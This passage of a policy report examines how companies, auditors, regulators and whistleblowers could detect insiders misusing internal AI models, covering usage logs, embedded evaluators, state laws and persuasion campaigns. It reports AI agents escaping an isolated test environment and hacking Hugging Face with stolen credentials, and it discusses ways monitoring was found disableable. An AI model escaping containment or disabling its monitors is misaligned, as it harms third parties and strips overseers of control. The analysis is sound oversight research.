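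Refusals and classifiers also have measurable failure rates, and confidence in them declines as people find new ways around them (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). A model can refuse only what it recognises, and a planner that sees one small part of a project has less information than a reviewer who can read the whole log.

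A model could also alert a designated reviewer when a request looks like part of an attempt to seize power. An alert comes sooner than a periodic review and doesn't depend on sampling. But it can be wrong, because novelists, historians and safety testers also describe coups in detail. At one false alert per million requests, the illustrative organisation would receive 177 a month. Someone might also give the model invented evidence to get a colleague into trouble. For both reasons, an alert should start a human review and have no automatic consequences.

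A model without guardrails might neither refuse a request nor raise an alert, and an insider with access to the weights of a model with guardrails could fine-tune it to stop doing either. A separate screening model on the server is harder to remove, because the insider would also need control over the server's software.

### Executives who control the logs

Senior executives may control the logs, access rules and reviews, or have authority over the people who do. They could exempt themselves from logging, shorten the retention period or choose the reviewers. Forethought says that protection for models without guardrails should hold up against senior executives. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that nobody acting alone can remove technically enforced rules.

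For logs, this means that nobody should be able to turn off recording alone. The servers could block a sensitive model from running while the log is unavailable. Any exemption could require approval from someone who reports to the board, and appear on a list that the board reads. The board could also keep its own copy of the log's latest fingerprint, so that it would have proof if an executive later rewrote the log.

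It is uncertain how many companies could enforce such rules against their own leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, notes that Google DeepMind has extended its safety framework to internal deployment. But it finds it unclear which body at the company could halt a deployment independently of the executives. If nobody can overrule executives on something as visible as a deployment, a log reviewer probably can't require them to explain their private requests.

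An internal audit team could support the reviewers by checking whether logs capture the relevant interactions and whether access controls work. Such a team reports to the board and, in the design that Gomez and colleagues describe, has access to information across the company. Auditors who only need to know whether the system works can look at procedures and test results, which exposes less sensitive information than reading employees' requests.

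Auditors can test the log and the reviewers by planting requests. If they send 300 through the normal tools and find every one in the log, they can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of such requests. If some of the planted requests resemble misuse, the share of these that reviewers report estimates r, the chance of recognition. Neither the staff who run the log nor the chief executive should know which requests are planted.

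Tests of internal monitoring can reveal serious gaps. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. According to thezvi, none was as severe as the ones the company already knew about. There were still simple ways to disable monitoring, which Anthropic describes only in the unredacted version of its report. It makes sense to withhold these details from the public, but an insider may well have read them.

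## Auditors, whistleblowers and traces outside the company

Outside reviewers, regulators, colleagues and the targets of the misuse may hold evidence that an executive can't delete, even one who can rewrite the company's logs. But the company can easily keep outsiders from getting some of this evidence, because it usually decides which of them have access and what they see.

### Access to the record of use

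Most outside testing of AI concerns what a model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal numerical values and get substantial information about it. At the highest, they can inspect the whole model and fine-tune it. But even an evaluator with full access to the weights could establish that the model gives excellent advice on seizing power, but not whether anybody at the company had asked for it.

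To learn that, a reviewer would need the log of internal use, a list of everyone exempt from logging, and the inventory of model copies. They would also need compute figures for each group of machines, to check that the log is complete. Staff would have to be able to talk to the reviewer in private, and the reviewer would have to report to someone other than management.

They would also have to choose what to read. Six reviewers who each read 50 records a week would get through about 1,300 a month. In the illustrative organisation of 1,000 researchers, they would have roughly a one in 3,000 chance of finding any of 50 requests about a secret plan. It makes more sense to start with the people whom the company's own reviewers find hardest to question. A chief executive who sends 100 requests every working day produces about 2,100 a month, and six people with a screening model could cover all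 of them.

Companies have a reason to refuse access to the log, since it is full of trade secrets and private questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute that works on such audits. As MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarises it, credible audits depend on deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish.

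AVERI and Google have tried one way to provide such access. In a pilot they described in August 2026, AVERI's test questions and Google's model entered a secure enclave, a sealed part of a server that runs only code both sides have approved. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never received the weights. The same design might let an auditor's screening model read a usage log and release only the suspicious entries.

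That would require much more computing than the pilot, which ran on a single H100. The pilot also relied on Google's own services to sign the proof of which code the enclave was running, and AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. AVERI accepted this for a test of a model's safety, but in an investigation of a chief executive, people who work for the suspect would control the proof.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

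In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI on September 12, but the two companies have since done quite different things.

Anthropic announced in mid-October that it had given six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, the access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues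 who work on alignment risks.

This comes closest to the access an auditor would need, but METR cannot see customer data, so it would probably miss an insider who ran a persuasion campaign through an ordinary customer account. It is also unclear whether the six can search what individual staff, including executives, have asked the models.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But those inspectors answer to a public authority, whereas Anthropic chose METR. The arrangements also differ in the number of people involved. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The sampling arithmetic supports his argument,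 though he was commenting as an outsider.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project that includes the use of models inside the company.

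| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts of training and test runs |
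| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; others only after OpenAI knows | Researchers who can provide context |
| Company's power over publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what staff said unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

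All four OpenAI projects look for misbehaving models. Apollo Research's is the most relevant because it has to examine internal use to find out whether models tried to undermine the company's safeguards. But like Anthropic's own monitors, it could miss a model that obediently helped an executive plan a coup. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, and Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

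The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the most important omission for this problem, because an executive with a secret exemption from logging would be breaking a company rule, and nobody is assigned to look for that.

Transluce's reporting terms would be useful against a suspect executive. Transluce sends its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain directly to the committee about access. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If an evaluator ever asked for executives' records, a refusal would at least become public.

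Outside evaluators have already done work relevant to logs. In October 2026, METR published the results of a test at OpenAI similar to its earlier one at Anthropic. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

Money can also compromise an outside reviewer. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies supply access and tokens. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, already a business partner, as an embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that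 companies may pay their auditors but not choose them.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The agreement commits each company to four layers of control (quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

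Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord commits companies to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways. It doesn't mention people who misuse a model that works as designed. An auditor could therefore approve every control in the accord without examining usage logs or compute accounts.

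The board committee is still a useful addition because it gives an auditor somewhere to report a chief executive's conduct. Many of the proposed safeguards for logs depend on having such a channel.

### What the law brings before an outsider

Under the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, regulators do not routinely receive a record of what a company's staff asked its models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the American and European rules as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law.

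| Rule | What reaches an outsider | Usage record? | Compute record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | No | No |
| Illinois' SB 315, audits from January 2028 | A yearly independent audit of compliance, with a public summary | Possibly, to the auditor | Possibly, to the auditor |
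| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company's safety framework, reports on models it places on the market, and reports of serious incidents | No | Only the compute used to train a model |

California's law addresses internal use, but the company writes the summaries itself, nobody independent verifies them, and the underlying data stays inside the company. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Private advice on how to take over a government doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

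New York's law has much the same structure. Kwon and Casper note that its register lists the companies for the state to watch, but not their internal systems. Neither law defines "extensively" in its rules on internal use, so a company has some room to decide when those rules apply.

Deadlines for reporting incidents don't help much either. They work if the company wants to know what happened but is slow to tell the state. A chief executive who is misusing a model is unlikely to report it, and whoever would normally file the report may never find out about the misuse.

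Illinois' law could go further because, from 2028, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether the company complies with its obligations, so the auditor would presumably examine the usage log only if the company's rules covered logging. If the company's published safety rules promised to log every executive's requests, for example, the auditor would have a reason to check that it did.

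The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so it at least covers mass persuasion. It also requires companies that sign it to give independent evaluators "appropriate" access to models, but doesn't define "appropriate". For systems used only inside a company, Kwon and Casper find that the main document is a high-level safety framework. The AI Act requires developers to document the compute used to train a general-purpose model, but this record doesn't include inference by staff.

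*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* makes a stronger proposal. It offers one reporting standard for the Californian, New York and European rules, and recommends that companies include indicators of insider threats in their reports and send these to regulators in confidence. This would bring human misuse into the reports, but the company would still choose and write the indicators, so the regulator would have to trust the people who might be under suspicion.

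Courts can demand much more once something has gone wrong. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. In such a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over internal records, including usage logs. But the state first needs to know of an incident, and a private plan might not produce one until it is too late.

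### A campaign has an audience

A persuasion campaign is harder to keep inside the company. To reach people, it needs accounts, websites or advertisements, and someone else runs the platforms that carry them. At the prices that Chen and colleagues measured on Meta's platforms, finding people for 10 million conversations would cost about $36 million, about 180 times the assumed $200,000 for inference. That spending would leave invoices and bank transfers. If one recipient in 100,000 complained, there would be 100 complaints.

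Three earlier cases illustrate how outsiders find such activity, and how they can miss it:

- Doppelganger, a Russian operation, copied the websites of well-known newspapers and filled them with false articles. EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, exposed it in 2022. The giveaway was a set of web addresses that closely imitated the real ones.
- Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the 2024 US election for fake news sites and social media accounts. OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts in August 2024, a week after Microsoft had published a report on the operation. OpenAI acknowledged that Microsoft's information had helped its investigation.
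- The experiment on a Reddit debating forum that Davidson recalled was the work of researchers linked to the University of Zurich. They posted AI-written comments for months, and the forum's moderators learned about the study in 2025 because the researchers told them.

Nobody found any of these cases by counting chips. In the first two, investigators followed material that the operators had published. The Reddit case is less reassuring because the comments were public the whole time, yet the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. But it was a small experiment on one forum, and the operators of a campaign with millions of conversations would have far more chances to make a mistake.

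Exposure doesn't necessarily end an operation. In May 2024, almost two years after EU DisinfoLab exposed Doppelganger, OpenAI reported that people behind the operation had been using its models. An insider trying to influence one election needs only a few weeks, and the effects of AI persuasion fade slowly enough to last until the vote.

Finding the accounts also doesn't identify the insider. Investigators who suspect that a message came from a particular company's model can ask the company to search its log for the text. This is much easier than screening millions of requests for signs of a plot, because the investigators already know what to look for. The search works only if the company kept the text and someone independent carries it out.

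AI companies look for influence operations themselves, but mostly among their customers. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of its main process for managing severe risks and said it would address it through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse of its products. The team that investigates customers may never notice an employee who generates messages with an internal tool.

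When an insider plans privately with an AI, the plan may exist only as text that the insider reads. The first outward sign may be an action such as an unusual appointment, a contract or a phone call to a general. By then, nobody outside could tell that an AI had helped.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the clearest recent example of outsiders noticing something before an AI company did, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13, 2026. No human insider was involved. The agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report.

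| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | July 11 | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | July 16 | 5 |
| OpenAI traces it to its own agents | July 20 | 9 |
| OpenAI announces this | July 21 | 10 |
| OpenAI and outside reviewers agree on the scope of a review | July 29 | 18 |
| The reviewers publish their findings | August 26 | 46 |
| California sues | November 16 | 128 |

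The victim made the attack public four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. This suggests that OpenAI had the evidence in its records but that nobody had recognised it in time. Bonta goes further and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

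A human insider would probably be harder to detect than these agents. The agents acted without authorisation, so once OpenAI suspected them, its management had good reason to search the records. An insider who was an executive could delay or redirect such a search. The agents also attacked a company with its own security staff, and a careful insider could avoid such a target.

Harm that reaches someone else's computers can still leave records that the company cannot delete. Hugging Face controlled its own records, so OpenAI's managers could not delete them. Cyber offence by an insider would often create victims who hold such records, while political advice would not.

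The delays carry over too. Nine days is quick compared with the three months Anthropic went without noticing the earliest of its own models' break-ins. But a 30-day persuasion campaign that began on July 11 would have ended more than two weeks before the outside reviewers published. Those reviewers had the company's consent and were investigating an incident whose culprit everyone already knew.

The three reviewers also had little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI, although only two days were planned at first. They reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt,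 wrote that these analyses often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

This is a warning for any plan that relies on AI to screen usage logs. The reviewers made mistakes even though they were looking for a dramatic attack that they knew had happened. Software that made similar mistakes could easily miss a few politely worded requests for political advice.

### What colleagues could report

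Someone who works with an executive every day might notice signs that an outsider would miss, such as a project that nobody will explain or an exemption from logging with no obvious purpose. Colleagues can also report conduct that breaks no reporting rule. But any such report depends on a colleague noticing something and deciding to speak up.

If n people see something suspicious, and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, then

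chance that at least one reports = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| People who see something | Chance of a report if q = 5% | Chance of a report if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Both values of q are illustrative. A hidden training run on 160,000 chips might belong in the top row, because other teams would lose machines and engineers would have to keep it running. A persuasion campaign might involve two people who buy advertisements and set up accounts. An executive who privately asks a model for advice may belong in the last row.

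Automation makes a report less likely for larger projects, because AI labour can replace potential objectors in a company as well as in an army. If agents run the clusters and fix the crashes, a project that once needed 100 engineers may need ten. If q stayed at 5%, the chance of a report would fall from 99% to 40%. The executive might also choose the remaining ten for their loyalty, which would lower q.

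The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but what happens to one person can influence what others do. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, if fear of dismissal cut q from 5% to 1% in the ten-person case, it would lower the chance that anyone speaks up about as much as removing eight of the ten witnesses.

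Embedded evaluators could give staff a safer way to raise concerns, but OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research makes this difficult. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the company would learn who had come forward. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

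Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees", defined as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who finds an unlogged server may not qualify. California protects employees more generally when they report suspected breaches of the law, but asking a model for political advice may be legal, so reporting it may not be protected. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's law.

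SB 53 has one rule for cases where the suspect is an officer or director. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and must regularly share the reports with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Extending that channel to all staff, and letting embedded evaluators receive reports without telling management, would make it safer for witnesses to speak but would not reveal misuse seen only by the insider committing it.
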